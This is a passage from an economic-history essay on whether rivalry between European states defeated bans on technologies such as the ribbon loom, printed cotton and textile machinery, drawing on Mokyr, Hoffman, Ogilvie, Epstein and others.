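The rivals can also be cities rather than sovereign states. *Spatial competition, innovation and institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2020) studies firms and skilled craftsmen in cities that trade with each other. Every firm has access to a modern technology that does not require skilled workers. Craftsmen who would lose their higher wages can form a guild to resist it. A firm that wants to adopt the technology must then buy them out. In the model, this payment represents everything employers did to overcome resistance, including paying for poor relief, hiring guards and lobbying the government for troops.

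For a guild to stop resisting a new technology, the profits from adoption must cover the cost of buying out the craftsmen. Those profits depend on how many customers a lower price would attract. If the next city is far away, or its goods are expensive to transport, a firm that cuts its price wins few new buyers and cannot afford to compensate anyone. As population grows and transport gets cheaper, firms in different cities compete more closely for the same buyers, and a price cut wins more of them. At some point the firm can pay off its craftsmen and still make money, so the guild has no reason to keep resisting.

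This result comes from competition between places controlled by separate guilds; a large market alone is not enough. Desmet and colleagues fitted the model mostly to data from before 1600 and found that it correctly predicted when the Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence began. That is a more demanding test than explaining dates already used to build the model, although at least one of the figures they fitted came from a later period. They also had to rule out the possibility that adoption pays for itself without any trade between cities. This may happen if buyers switch easily between the products of different industries, but then guilds would never have had a reason to resist.

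Two historical cases cited in support of the model fit it well. In 1604 Leiden's city government refused to support the guilds' request to ban a new ribbon loom because it feared that the industry would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker. And according to the historian Kevin Binfield, the mill workers associated with the Luddites turned against machinery only after Britain cut off trade with France in 1811, and they stopped resisting after trade resumed in 1817. The Luddite case is more interesting because resistance grew when foreign competition disappeared. But this also happened during a major war, when workers had many other grievances.

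Leiden and Delft were in the same country. If Desmet and colleagues are right, a unified state could have enjoyed much of the benefit of fragmentation as long as its guilds were local and its cities traded with each other. An organization of workers as large as the market would have stopped the process. National trade unions appeared in the second half of the nineteenth century, but Desmet and colleagues argue that the Industrial Revolution was irreversible by then.

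### How many rulers have to agree

If states decide independently, a technology is more likely to be allowed somewhere when there are more states. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each state blocks it with probability 0.9. The chance that all of 10 states block it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With 50 states the chance is about 0.5 percent, so at least one would almost certainly allow it. This argument is a version of Mokyr's answer to Cardwell's law.

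The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that states decide independently. If the 50 states copied five leading powers, all 50 would block 59 percent of the time, and if they copied only one, all 50 would block 90 percent of the time. A shared fear also makes it more likely that every state blocks. Suppose that half the time an alarming event makes each state block with probability 0.99, and the rest of the time the probability is 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all 50 block rises from 0.5 percent to about 30 percent. A historian who knew only the average blocking rate could not tell which of these cases applied.

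Punishment makes agreement more likely by changing what each state wants to do. The ruler who gave in to a hostile neighbour valued adopting at 84 and blocking at 75, so if other states could impose a penalty of more than 9, perhaps by closing their ports, that ruler would block again. If penalties raised each state's probability of blocking from 0.9 to 0.99, all 50 would block 61 percent of the time, and at 0.999 they would do so 95 percent of the time. But closing a port also hurts the country that closes it, so each state would rather leave the punishment to others. If the technology is useful in war, a state that adopts it also becomes harder to punish every year.

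Not every defector matters, either. A tiny state that permits a new kind of gun may be too poor to make many. If only five of the 50 states are large enough to develop a technology or threaten anyone with it, the relevant figure is again 59 percent, even if all 50 decide independently.

### The unilateralist's curse

Economic historians usually view the one permissive state favorably. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine the downside of such unilateral action in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several agents who want only the common good, each able to take an action that would affect all the others. If each acts on its own judgment of whether the action is worthwhile, it will happen more often than it should.

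This happens because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Suppose that a technology really is harmful, and that each of 10 governments has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent, and with 50 governments it is 99.5 percent. The arithmetic is the same as before, but here no government needs to be greedy or afraid of conquest. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

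Bostrom and colleagues therefore argue for a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should be reluctant to act alone on their own judgment. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede the historical record does not clearly support the principle. The European cases are an obvious reason to doubt it. If the publisher in Leiden had deferred to the majority of Europe's authorities, Galileo's *Discorsi* would have stayed out of print. But the historical record is biased toward defiance in one respect, because nobody would have been left to record an act of defiance that destroyed civilization.

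Having more independent states is therefore better if the main danger is blocking a good technology, but each additional state adds risk if one release of a bad technology would harm everyone permanently.

### What has to be true of the technology

All the models in which competition defeats blocking make assumptions about the technology, and the first is that it raises output quickly. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, adoption is free and raises output at once, before the invader arrives. Suppose instead that the technology in the first example takes ten years to raise output and the war comes in five. Permitting it is then worth 0.7 × 0.75 × 100 = 52.5 to the ruler, who risks overthrow and gets no protection in return. Blocking is worth 75, so the ruler would keep blocking even though the neighbour was just as dangerous.

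The technology, or the people and money behind it, must also be able to move. In Karayalcin's model, rulers compete for taxpayers who can leave. In the model of the guilds, firms in every city can use the modern technology without skilled craftsmen. If the technology depended on a few specialists who could not emigrate, or on a material found in one place, a single government might be able to stop it everywhere.

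For rivalry to stop a ruler from blocking a technology, rivals must want it too, and blocking it must leave the country dangerously behind them. *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* gives a reason to doubt the second condition. In its model, the most advanced countries advance the world's technology and others build on their work, so "cutthroat" American institutions may allow gentler ones to survive in Scandinavia. A country that can copy a technology later has less reason to hurry. But falling behind is still dangerous if the leading country can use a short lead to win a war, or can keep its methods secret.

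Finally, the technology in these models benefits the country that adopts it. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that a planner who cared only about output would always innovate, but this follows from their assumption that innovation raises output and costs nothing. If permitting the technology in the first example also carried a 15 percent chance of an accident that ruined the ruler, permitting it would be worth about 71, and the ruler would block it despite the 25 percent chance of conquest. But if an accident in the neighbour's country would ruin both rulers, blocking at home would offer much less safety, and the ruler would have a strong reason to try to stop the neighbour too.

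## The case that fragmentation is not the explanation

Many historians doubt that rivalry between states explains much about why Europe got rich. Their simplest objection, which Mokyr himself accepts, is that other parts of the world also had rival states and did not industrialize. Rivalry could still have stopped European rulers from blocking new techniques, if the models describe their incentives correctly.

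### Rivalry without invention

After the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, the states that replaced it in India fought each other almost constantly. They had an active market for weapons and soldiers and quickly adopted the latest guns and tactics, but most of the innovations came from Western Europe. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World*, Hoffman (2012) uses India to argue that rivalry alone does not produce new technology, and says it also failed to do so in Southeast Asia.

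Hoffman compares European war to a tournament. Two rulers can compete for a prize P, which may be land, trade or glory. Each ruler who enters pays a fixed cost b for an army, a navy and a tax system, and then decides how much to spend on winning. A ruler's chance of victory is his share of the total spending. Spending also has a political cost, c per unit, because taxpayers and nobles resist. If ruler 2 has the higher political cost, both rulers fight when

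P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

and together they spend P/(c₁ + c₂). Armies learn by fighting, so each unit of spending is another chance to hit on a better weapon or tactic.

Suppose the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 10 and both political costs are 1. The right-hand side is 40, so the rulers fight, and they spend 50 between them. If both political costs rise to 4, the rulers still fight, because the ratio of the two costs hasn't changed, but they spend only 12.5 and learn much less. Hoffman thinks something like this happened in India. The new states struggled to take revenue out of local control, and feuds within ruling families made victory less valuable because the winner might soon lose the throne to a relative.

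Heavy spending on war is not enough. Rulers must also spend the money on gunpowder weapons and be able to get each other's latest improvements cheaply. Between 1500 and 1799 China was at war with foreign enemies 56 percent of the time, slightly more than France or England, but only 3 percent of the time if wars against nomads are excluded. Guns were not much use against nomads, who had no cities to besiege and could ride off into the steppe. A review in Insight Turkey, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2017), quotes Hoffman's later book of the same name as saying that only Western Europe met all the conditions without interruption from 1400.

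This is a good argument against the view that division is sufficient for innovation, but division may still be necessary. Hoffman's tournament stops when one ruler defeats all the others. Japanese soldiers worked out how to keep up continuous musket fire about twenty years before Europeans did, but progress ended after the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country. Hoffman argues that the technology stagnated because the shoguns had nobody left to fight, and he rejects the familiar story, which Mokyr also tells, that they banned guns. They disarmed the population but kept their own guns and required the lords to have them too.

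Other parts of the model give less support to the states system as an explanation. It requires two rulers who are willing to fight, and adding more makes no important difference, so Europe's large number of states may not have mattered much for military innovation. Hoffman also finds that between 1500 and 1790 no major European monarch lost his throne by losing a war, except a civil war. The fear of conquest that makes rulers give way in the models may therefore have been weak in the larger states, where kings fought mostly for glory and their subjects paid for it.

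The historian Tonio Andrade, whose work Koyama discusses, points out that China was often divided and at war before 1683. He therefore doubts that a competitive states system explains the differences in military technology between China and Europe before then. But he accepts that competition between states drove military innovation, so his evidence also suggests that it did so in China when China was divided. Division did not lead to sustained economic growth there, even though it lasted more than three centuries between the Han and Sui dynasties. Europe's division also took a very long time to bring benefits, and many parts of Western Europe lagged behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after it began.

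Mokyr's market for ideas may explain such cases. But Koyama notes that scholars have studied Europe and China far more closely than India or the Middle East, where the explanation matters most, so nobody has tested it properly there.

### The Song dynasty

Some large empires were also very inventive. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese printers experimented with movable type, sailors navigated by magnetic compass and the government issued paper money. A military manual of 1044 contained recipes for gunpowder. It is hard to see why so many new techniques appeared under the Song if a single government over a huge territory tends to suppress them.

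One reply is that the Song, unlike the later Ming, did not rule a unified empire. The Liao held land to the north and the Western Xia to the northwest, and from 1005 the Song paid the Liao silver and silk every year to keep the peace. In 1127 another northern power, the Jin, captured the Song capital and took over northern China. The Mongols eventually conquered the rest. These threats gave the Song good reason to want better weapons, but they less obviously explain movable type.

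The Song dynasty can support either side of the argument. It shows at least that an emperor who governed tens of millions of people did not automatically suppress their inventions, which is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Song growth did not last, as believers in fragmentation can also point out, but divided regions had temporary growth too. Koyama calls such periods "growth efflorescences", a term he borrows from the historian Jack Goldstone, because trade and cities expand but continuous innovation does not follow. By one estimate that Koyama cites, income per person in fifteenth-century Italy, a divided region, was as high as anything Britain achieved before 1800, yet Italy did not go on to have the first industrial revolution.

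### What division cost

Rivalry between states was expensive. The principal European powers were at war 71 percent of the time in the second half of the sixteenth century, and the major ones typically spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets directly on their armies and navies. In 1776 the central government of China collected at most about 7 grams of silver per person in tax, while France collected 61 and England 180. Governments could have spent most of that money on something more useful. However, Koyama cites research he did with two colleagues that found wars were more frequent in Europe, but the most devastating ones before modern times were in China.

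Borders also multiplied the authorities who could tax or forbid a product. *The Economics of Guilds*, by the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, describes a bargain in which a guild obtained a legal monopoly from a ruler or town council and shared the profits in return. Governments enforced these monopolies against foreigners as well as locals. Most European states, for example, blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on a loom that their own guilds had forbidden.

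A government that cannot stop a machine abroad may still be able to keep out what the machine makes, which is a serious problem for the argument that rivalry defeats bans. The worsted weavers' guilds of Württemberg, in southwestern Germany, opposed new techniques that weavers in England and the Netherlands were already using. Ogilvie reports in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* that the guilds survived for centuries, even though foreign competition should in theory have forced them to change, because they sold in markets protected by trade barriers, transport costs and political coercion. The threat that innovators would leave did not force change either. Moving abroad and working illegally are both expensive, so a ban could discourage many potential innovators even if a few determined ones got round it.

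Some of Ogilvie's own evidence suggests that political division weakened the guilds, so it would be too strong to say that division made them powerful. English textile machinery first reached German-speaking Europe in the Rhineland and Saxony. The Rhineland's territories were so small that entrepreneurs could escape guild opposition by getting a factory permit from a neighbouring state. In Saxony, the rulers had been weakening the guilds since the sixteenth century. In England and the Low Countries, towns competed with each other and limited one another's ability to obtain privileges. Political division seems to have given guilds more governments to bargain with and their opponents more places to go. Which effect was larger probably depended on how easily goods crossed the border.

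The historian S. R. Epstein argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) that this view of the guilds is too negative and that their main purpose was training. A master lost time and materials on a beginner and recovered the cost by paying low wages once the apprentice had become useful. Without enforcement, the apprentice could leave at that point for a rival who had no training costs to recover, and masters would train fewer people. Guilds punished this poaching. They also spread techniques, because journeymen travelled between towns for work, and they allowed inventors to profit from trade secrets.

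Epstein also doubts that guilds could have stopped much innovation even if they had wanted to. In seventeenth-century London, a city approaching half a million people, the coopers' guild inspected no more than 30 workshops every three months. Inspectors usually saw only the finished product, so a craftsman could change how he made it without anyone noticing. If one guild refused an innovation, another was likely to adopt it. Epstein cites an estimate that output per worker in the guild-controlled production of fine woollens rose by about 240 percent between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries.

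Ogilvie replies to Epstein that if guilds were too weak to enforce their bans, they were also too weak to enforce apprenticeship. She adds that private contracts and ordinary courts could enforce apprenticeship, and that in a database of more than a thousand Italian guilds, 677 did not officially recognize apprenticeships. Her argument seems right but incomplete, since a guild might well find it easier to catch a runaway apprentice than to detect a secret improvement to a dye. Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy*, objected in turn that Ogilvie had wrongly treated Württemberg as typical of Europe.

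Ogilvie later assembled more than 17,000 observations of guilds across Europe for her book *The European Guilds*, and found that Britain and the Low Countries, where guilds were weakest, had the best economic performance. In a review of the book, the historian Jan de Vries (2019) was not convinced that weak guilds were the reason, because northwestern Europe differed from the rest of the continent in many other ways.

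The two sides largely agree that governments, rather than competition, ended most of the guilds on the European continent. France abolished its guilds in 1791, after a revolution, and then imposed the reform on countries it conquered. In Austria, Spain and several other countries, guilds lasted until the 1860s or later. For a few years Napoleon came close to creating the single European empire that Mokyr and Scheidel think Europe was better off without, and his armies removed barriers to new technology that had survived centuries of rivalry between states.

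### Coal and colonies

A group of historians known as the California School, because many of them worked at universities there, question the timing that the argument depends on. In their view, the richest parts of China and Europe were about equally prosperous until well into the eighteenth century, and sustained growth in Britain began only near the end of that century. Europe had by then been divided for more than a thousand years. Since fragmentation was present for so long without making Europe richer than China, it is not a very promising explanation for a change that happened so late.

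Kenneth Pomeranz, the best-known member of the group, put more weight on coal and colonies in *The Great Divergence* (2000). Before industrialization, food, fuel and fibre all came from the land, so a growing population eventually ran short of it. Britain had coal close to its centres of industry, whereas much of China's coal lay in the north, far from the workshops of the Yangtze delta. Britain could also import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas instead of using its own land to produce substitutes. Pomeranz called this overseas land "ghost acreage". On this account, the Yangtze delta fell behind because it ran into a shortage of land that Britain was lucky to escape, so the explanation does not require an emperor who suppressed machines.

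Some economic historians dispute the dates. Stephen Broadberry and several colleagues estimate that British income per person began to rise much earlier than the California School believes. Koyama argues that even if the divergence was late, its causes may have been at work long before. Scheidel has a different reply, which is that the colonies depended on fragmentation. He argues that rivalry gave European states a reason to send ships across the Atlantic, and that small trading states such as Genoa supplied much of the expertise. He thinks a surviving Roman Empire would have had little interest in doing the same.

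That is plausible for the colonies but does not explain the coal, which would have been there whoever governed Britain. Coal is not a complete explanation either, because someone had to build the engines that burned it, and they could do so only if no one had the power to stop them. Pomeranz's argument makes fragmentation seem less important but does not show that it was irrelevant.

### Exploring and catching up

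The economist Carl Benedikt Frey's book *How Progress Ends* (2025) argues that decentralization helps people explore unfamiliar technology, while central coordination helps a country spread technology that already works. His magazine article *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) gives several examples from the twentieth century. The Soviet Union followed Sputnik with the first man in space but fell behind in computing, where planners at a single centre in Zelenograd could not match the many firms of Silicon Valley. Japan coordinated its industry so well that by 1980 its car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, but it struggled when innovation shifted to software. France and Italy also caught up quickly after the Second World War and then slowed.

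This could explain why both sides in the debate about empires have good examples. But decentralization in Frey's sense is not the same as political fragmentation. His most successful case is the United States, a single country where antitrust policy opened markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated. Silicon Valley competed with the more hierarchical cluster of firms around Route 128 near Boston under the same federal government. A unified state can apparently have a great deal of exploration if it leaves people free to try things.

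But a government that permits exploration can later restrict it. Frey believes this is happening in China, where licences and credit increasingly go to politically reliable companies and provincial experiments have declined. He also wants governments to protect competition in AI, because he expects concentration to prevent breakthroughs. If he is right, a government could slow AI research considerably without banning anything, while also getting better at spreading existing systems.

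### Growth and bans

Most of these objections are about whether fragmentation caused Europe's growth. Fragmentation could have made bans fail even if it did nothing for growth. Suppose Pomeranz is right that Britain industrialized because of its coal and colonies. If the king of France had then forbidden steam engines, British competition in trade and war could still have forced him to lift the ban. This requires only a rival with the technology and a reason to use it, however the rival came to have it.

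India is one of the best cases against the idea that rivalry produces inventions, but its rulers adopted European weapons quickly, and adoption is what matters for bans. Hoffman does not describe any Indian ruler who tried to forbid the new guns, so India is not a direct test. But a ruler who had tried would have faced neighbours who were buying them.

Fragmentation may also have caused growth without defeating any bans. In Hoffman's tournament model, European weapons improved because kings spent so much on war, and this explanation would work just as well if nobody had ever tried to suppress guns.

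Ogilvie's evidence from Württemberg damages the claim about bans more than anything in Pomeranz does. The guilds there resisted new techniques for centuries, while other parts of a divided Europe grew rich. Europe's overall success is therefore weak evidence of how long a ban could last in any one part of it. Finding that out requires studying particular bans and what the neighbours did.

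## Whether neighbouring states defeated European bans

A ban could fail because producers moved to a state that permitted the technology, because people at home used it secretly or smuggled in its products, or because the government repealed the ban. Smuggling and repeal can also happen inside a unified empire, so a failed ban supports the argument about fragmentation only if a neighbouring state contributed to the failure. These causes are not easy to separate, because a government may repeal a ban after seeing its neighbours profit from the technology.

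### The ribbon loom

Fashionable Europeans in the seventeenth century wore ribbons on their breeches, stockings and dresses. An ordinary loom wove ribbons one at a time, but on the ribbon loom a weaver worked a lever that drove a row of small shuttles through several at once. The historian Susanna Burghartz writes in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus* that one person could weave up to sixteen this way. The loom, which some towns banned, was an ancestor of the power loom, since according to Usher's *A History of Mechanical Inventions* it contained all the essential mechanical principles of automatic weaving by the 1760s.

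Nobody is sure who invented the ribbon loom. A Venetian writer of 1629 placed the invention in Danzig about 1579 and claimed that the city council, worried about its poor weavers, had the inventor secretly strangled. This account is suspect because it closely resembles the story that Tiberius executed the inventor of unbreakable glass. A Dutch writer placed the invention in Leiden about 1621, which must be too late, because the guilds there were already asking for a ban in 1604. Holland passed ordinances regulating the loom in 1623, 1639 and 1648, and the Dutch also strictly prohibited its export. After 1650 the Spanish Netherlands, Nuremberg and Cologne also issued rules on the loom.

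Karl Marx lists some of the later dates in *Capital*, in a passage that Bibliomania reproduces. Cologne prohibited the loom in 1676, and the senate of Hamburg had it burnt in public. In February 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor, who presided over several hundred German territories, forbade its use throughout Germany, and Charles VI renewed the ban in 1719. Burghartz confirms both years but says the imperial ban was on selling goods made on the loom. A ban on sales, unlike a ban on use, could hurt producers whom the emperor did not rule.

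The most important of these producers were in Basel. The city lay just outside the Empire's jurisdiction, thanks to an exemption for the Swiss that its mayor had negotiated in 1648. Early in 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann came home to Basel after a long stay with relatives in Amsterdam, bringing a loom he had smuggled out of Haarlem. He persuaded the city council to allow it, and by 1670 there were 22 in operation. If each wove sixteen ribbons at once, they did the work of 352 ordinary looms. The Historisches Museum Basel credits this growth to local weavers who reconstructed the design, in a ribbon trade that refugees from the Netherlands and France had started earlier in the century.

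Basel's guild weavers complained to the council in 1670. They feared the competition and worried that the Empire would shut out all Basel ribbons, which critics there already considered inferior. The council sided with the merchants, who had offered to pay a new export tax on whatever the looms produced. Rulers in economists' models make a similar calculation, except that the council was weighing tax revenue and exports rather than the danger of conquest.

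Basel did more than any other city to defeat Europe's ban on the loom, but it was not especially open and could enforce a ban of its own. In the late sixteenth century its clergy and guilds stopped Protestant immigrants from setting up silk works with as many as two thousand workers. In 1745 the council forbade the ribbon firms to dye their own silk, to protect the guild dyers, and that ban held. The firms had been sending yarn to Zurich, Bern, northern Italy and even Holland to get fashionable colours, but the local dyers apparently adapted, since Burghartz knows of no further complaints after mid-century.

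Basel was already becoming the Empire's leading supplier of silk ribbons in the 1680s, so the emperor was trying to stop a competitor with a head start. His ban may even have helped Basel, since any German weaver who obeyed it gave up the best machine. The more serious threat came in 1719, when Augsburg's braid makers persuaded the emperor to renew the import ban. Basel's merchants warned that several thousand people would starve in the city and its countryside, and that poor spinners in Zurich, Bern and Lucerne would suffer too. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but they did send diplomats to Vienna, with little success. The city then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that preserved its access to the fair there.

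Frankfurt, which helped with this evasion, was inside the Empire. The emperor relied on local authorities to enforce his ban, and Frankfurt wanted goods for its fair. German producers broke the ban as well. Usher finds the loom in the more important ribbon-making districts of Germany by the end of the seventeenth century. Cologne's own ban on the loom, in 1676, may not explain the city's decline in silk. German History in Documents and Images' *Manufacturing Silk (1750)* records that Cologne lost its lead in German silk to Krefeld in the late seventeenth century, not long after the ban. But Cologne's importance had been declining for some time, and Krefeld also attracted Mennonites whom other towns had driven out.

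In July 1749 Frederick II of Prussia allowed ribbon makers in all his lands to install looms of the Swiss kind. He argued that Prussian makers could not compete with Swiss and Dutch ribbons, which were much cheaper, and he saw no point in giving up a useful machine just because foreign regulations treated it as improper. His decision is a clear example of a neighbour's success changing a ruler's mind, but it came 82 years after the loom reached Basel. Saxony openly allowed the loom in 1765.

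Frederick kept the guilds. He gave the loom to guild masters and protected the journeymen and apprentices who worked on it from being called dishonourable. In Epstein and Prak's essay collection *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), Ulrich Pfister concludes that guild training was critical to the spread of a machine that individual guild members might resist.

The bans on the loom were probably the closest early modern Europe came to a coordinated ban on a machine, but the coordination was loose. Towns acted separately over about a century, and the emperor added a general prohibition that he lacked the means to enforce. Basel got the loom through exit and could go on selling in the Empire through evasion, and competition from Basel explains much of Prussia's reversal. The emperor could not reach Basel's looms, but the city's alarm in 1719 suggests that his ban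 could have done real damage by closing their best market if Frankfurt had enforced it.

### Printed cotton

Printed cotton, unlike the labour-saving ribbon loom, was a new product, and it competed with wool, linen and silk. Europeans first imported painted cottons from India, then learned to print their own with wooden blocks, combining their knowledge of printing with Indian knowledge of dyes. In 1686 the French government banned the import of Indian prints and the printing of cotton in France. The ban lasted until 1759. Crosby (2015) calls this significantly longer than any other European country's ban, but disputes the usual view that the ban was a sustained effort to protect the older textile industries.

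Many French cotton printers and dealers moved to Geneva and western Switzerland, where they opened large works that divided the job among designers, engravers, printers, dyers and washers. Burghartz dates this migration from 1685, a year before the cotton ban, when Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes and ended the toleration of Protestants. Many of these people would have left even if France had welcomed their trade, but the ban gave them less reason to return and kept French printers from competing with them. Basel had a cotton-printing industry from the 1720s, and Mulhouse, a small republic surrounded by French territory, started one in 1746.

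French customers kept buying printed cotton from smugglers, despite fines and sentences to the galleys. By the 1750s a group of French economists was campaigning for repeal. One of them, the abbé Morellet, argued in 1758 that free manufacture would bring France the profits going to smugglers and foreign printers. The government lifted the ban the next year, after evasion and foreign competition had made it look pointless and expensive. France had also lost skills under the ban and had to bring some of them back from abroad. Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf, a German, had worked in Mulhouse before he founded the most famous French printworks at Jouy in 1760.

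England had similar laws, known as the Calico Acts. From 1701, Parliament prohibited the wearing of printed cottons from Asia, and in 1721 it passed a second act against wearing almost any printed cotton, including cloth printed in England. Textile printing survived because English printers could legally print for export, or on linen and fustian (a mixture of linen and cotton). Parliament confirmed the exception for fustian in 1736. Parliament repealed the ban in 1774 after lobbying by the English inventor Richard Arkwright, whose new machines could spin cotton thread strong enough for all-cotton cloth. Arkwright had more to do with the repeal than any foreign rival did. Some historians think that keeping Indian cloth out helped the English industry to grow.

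While repeatedly at war with each other, Britain and France both restricted printed cotton for several decades, without any agreement to do so. Each wanted to protect its existing textile industries, and neither had much reason to fear that printed cotton would decide a war. Smaller states willingly supplied the banned cloth, but this did not force either power to change its policy quickly.

### William Lee's stocking frame

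William Lee, the curate of a village near Nottingham, completed a knitting machine about 1589. A hand knitter could make at most 100 stitches a minute, while Lee's machine eventually made 1,000 to 1,500. In the popular version of the story, Queen Elizabeth refused him a patent because the machine would ruin poor hand knitters, and he took it to France.

Lee is a less clear example of exit than that version suggests. Some of the stories about him do not fit the known facts of his life. In the account Usher accepts, Lee asked for a monopoly and apparently did not get one. Nobody banned the frame, and silk workers in London were soon using it. When James I was no more encouraging than Elizabeth, Lee went to France at the invitation of Sully, Henry IV's chief minister. An assassin killed Henry in 1610 before they had settled the terms. The new government was hostile to Protestants, and Lee died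 in Paris the same year.

Lee's move to France failed. His brother James went back to England, and the industry grew up around Nottingham. Political fragmentation had given Lee a second king to ask for support, but his prospects in France depended on that king's survival. The knitting frame did spread abroad, and Burghartz finds a reference to it in the rules of Basel's knitters as early as 1607.

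### Keeping machines at home

Export bans try directly to stop technology from leaving, and they had a poor record long before Britain used them seriously. Epstein describes Europe's technological lead passing from northern Italy to southern Germany, the Low Countries and finally Britain, with each new leader adding its predecessor's innovations to its own. The Dutch did keep the ribbon loom out of Basel for a while. About sixty years passed between the first guild complaints in Leiden and Hoffmann's return to Basel.

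Britain tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from going abroad. From 1719 the law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign industries. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of textile machinery, and it later extended the ban to machinery used in other trades. It lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the last restrictions on machinery in 1843.

Workers were harder to stop from crossing borders than machines. According to Ogilvie, technology in this period spread most often through the migration of people who practised it. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship with one of Arkwright's partners, sailed for America in 1789 without any drawings. By the end of 1790 he had cotton-spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about two decades after Arkwright patented his. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in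 what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm went on to sell machinery across the continent.

British machine makers could then argue that the ban was driving their foreign customers to firms like Cockerill's. The cotton manufacturers who used the machines wanted to keep the ban. Parliament eventually sided with the machine makers, so the emigration that had created such firms helped to change its position. Continental industry took decades to catch up, but it is uncertain how much of that delay the ban caused, because war, expensive coal and a shortage of mechanics also held it back.

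### Bans that lasted for generations

The cases are usually told as failures, but every one of these bans stayed in law for more than fifty years.

| Ban | Years in law | Compliance | Main reason for repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gig mill, England | 258 (1551–1809) | Good until the late 1700s | Lobbying at home |
| Ribbon loom, Prussia under the imperial ban | 64 (1685–1749) | Uncertain | Cheap Swiss and Dutch ribbons |
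| Printed cotton, France | 73 (1686–1759) | Poor | Smuggling and lost profits |
| Most printed cotton, England | 53 (1721–1774) | Mixed, with legal substitutes | A domestic industry that wanted the market |
| Machinery exports, Britain | 69 (1774–1843) | Poor | Lobbying by machine makers |

These are famous cases, and historians may have forgotten many bans that collapsed within a few years. The table also records how long the laws existed, and they may not have worked for all of that time. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry made suppression hopeless, since a ban that holds for fifty years outlasts the working lives of the people who asked for it.

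The gig mill fits the argument least well, because foreigners had the machine. It took its basic form in the sixteenth century and, according to Usher, came into use on the continent. English workers still mostly kept it out, although Mokyr finds traces of it in the seventeenth century under the name "mozing mill". England may have been able to sustain the ban because finishing was only the last stage in making cloth. For a long time English merchants exported much of their woollen cloth unfinished, and workers in the Low Countries dyed and dressed it. Nobody seems to have measured the ban's economic cost.

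The harm done by guild restrictions is easier to see in other trades, such as precision instruments. England had the most advanced precision-instrument industry in Europe in the eighteenth century, partly, in Ogilvie's view, because the London guilds had stopped regulating it and newcomers could bring in methods from neighbouring crafts. French guilds fixed the size of workshops, the number of employees and the quantity each could produce, and even makers with royal protection could only partly escape these rules. The French restrictions survived even though Britain, a dangerous rival just across the Channel, had a better industry.

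### Britain, France and the Luddites

Parliament repealed its ban on gig mills in 1809, and the Luddites began destroying machines soon after. In Yorkshire, cloth finishers attacked gig mills and shearing frames. Around Nottingham, knitters broke stocking frames developed from Lee's. The government made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

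New machinery was only part of the Luddites' complaint. The Nottingham knitters used a type of machine invented more than two hundred years earlier, and they objected mainly to low wages and to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings. But the state clearly sided with the machine owners, as Mokyr thinks it usually did in this period.

Foreign competition alone cannot explain why British policy changed when it did. Britain was at war with Napoleon and needed the income from its industries, but it had been France's rival for more than a century, and for most of that time British authorities had enforced the gig mill ban. The government also had a good reason to crush the Luddites that had nothing to do with technology. It feared revolution, and armed men were destroying property at night.

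France had the same reason to fear falling behind its rival, Britain. Before the Revolution the Crown gave inventors pensions, monopolies and special privileges to get them around the guilds. Yet in Mokyr's account resistance appears to have been more successful in France than in Britain. Carpenters blocked the use of iron in construction, and papermakers used sabotage and arson against a machine that beat rags into pulp. In 1789 a crowd in Saint-Étienne destroyed the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who wanted to mass-produce tableware by machine. Gunsmiths fought Honoré Blanc's attempt to make muskets from interchangeable parts, a method that later became famous as the "American System".

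Mokyr describes the last royal governments as conservative but weak, and Napoleon's as aggressively in favour of new technology. He admits that the size of the difference between Britain and France is hard to test. If he is broadly right, rivalry affected what both governments wanted, but getting it depended on their strength at home, because they needed local officials to protect the workshops that housed new machines.

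Competition for customers may explain why handloom weavers lost to the power loom while farm labourers managed to delay the thresher. The weavers worked in an export trade, whereas the Corn Laws protected British grain from cheap imports until 1846. This explanation rests on only two cases. Mokyr points out in *Innovation and Its Enemies* that Britain as a whole remained protectionist until the 1840s and the United States was protectionist in the late nineteenth century, yet both were highly open to innovation.

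When a ban drove business to a competitor, that competitor was often in the same country. England's western counties lost business to Yorkshire when they resisted wool machinery. The main centres of English mechanical innovation were towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, which had no guilds. In the French province of Normandy, guild-free enclaves held 85 percent of cotton manufacturing by 1782 and all of the woollen, paper, glass and metal industries.

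## Whether unified states could suppress a technology

A German weaver who wanted to use the ribbon loom could move to Basel. According to the argument's second step, the subjects of a unified empire had nowhere similar to go, so a ban that failed in Europe would have held there. People who make this claim usually cite three examples: Ming China gave up its ocean-going fleets, the Ottoman sultans banned the printing press, and Tokugawa Japan gave up the gun. Specialists have since revised all three accounts. They doubt that the sultans ever issued the famous edicts, and they have found that Tokugawa Japan still had a great many guns.

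### The Ming fleets and the sea ban

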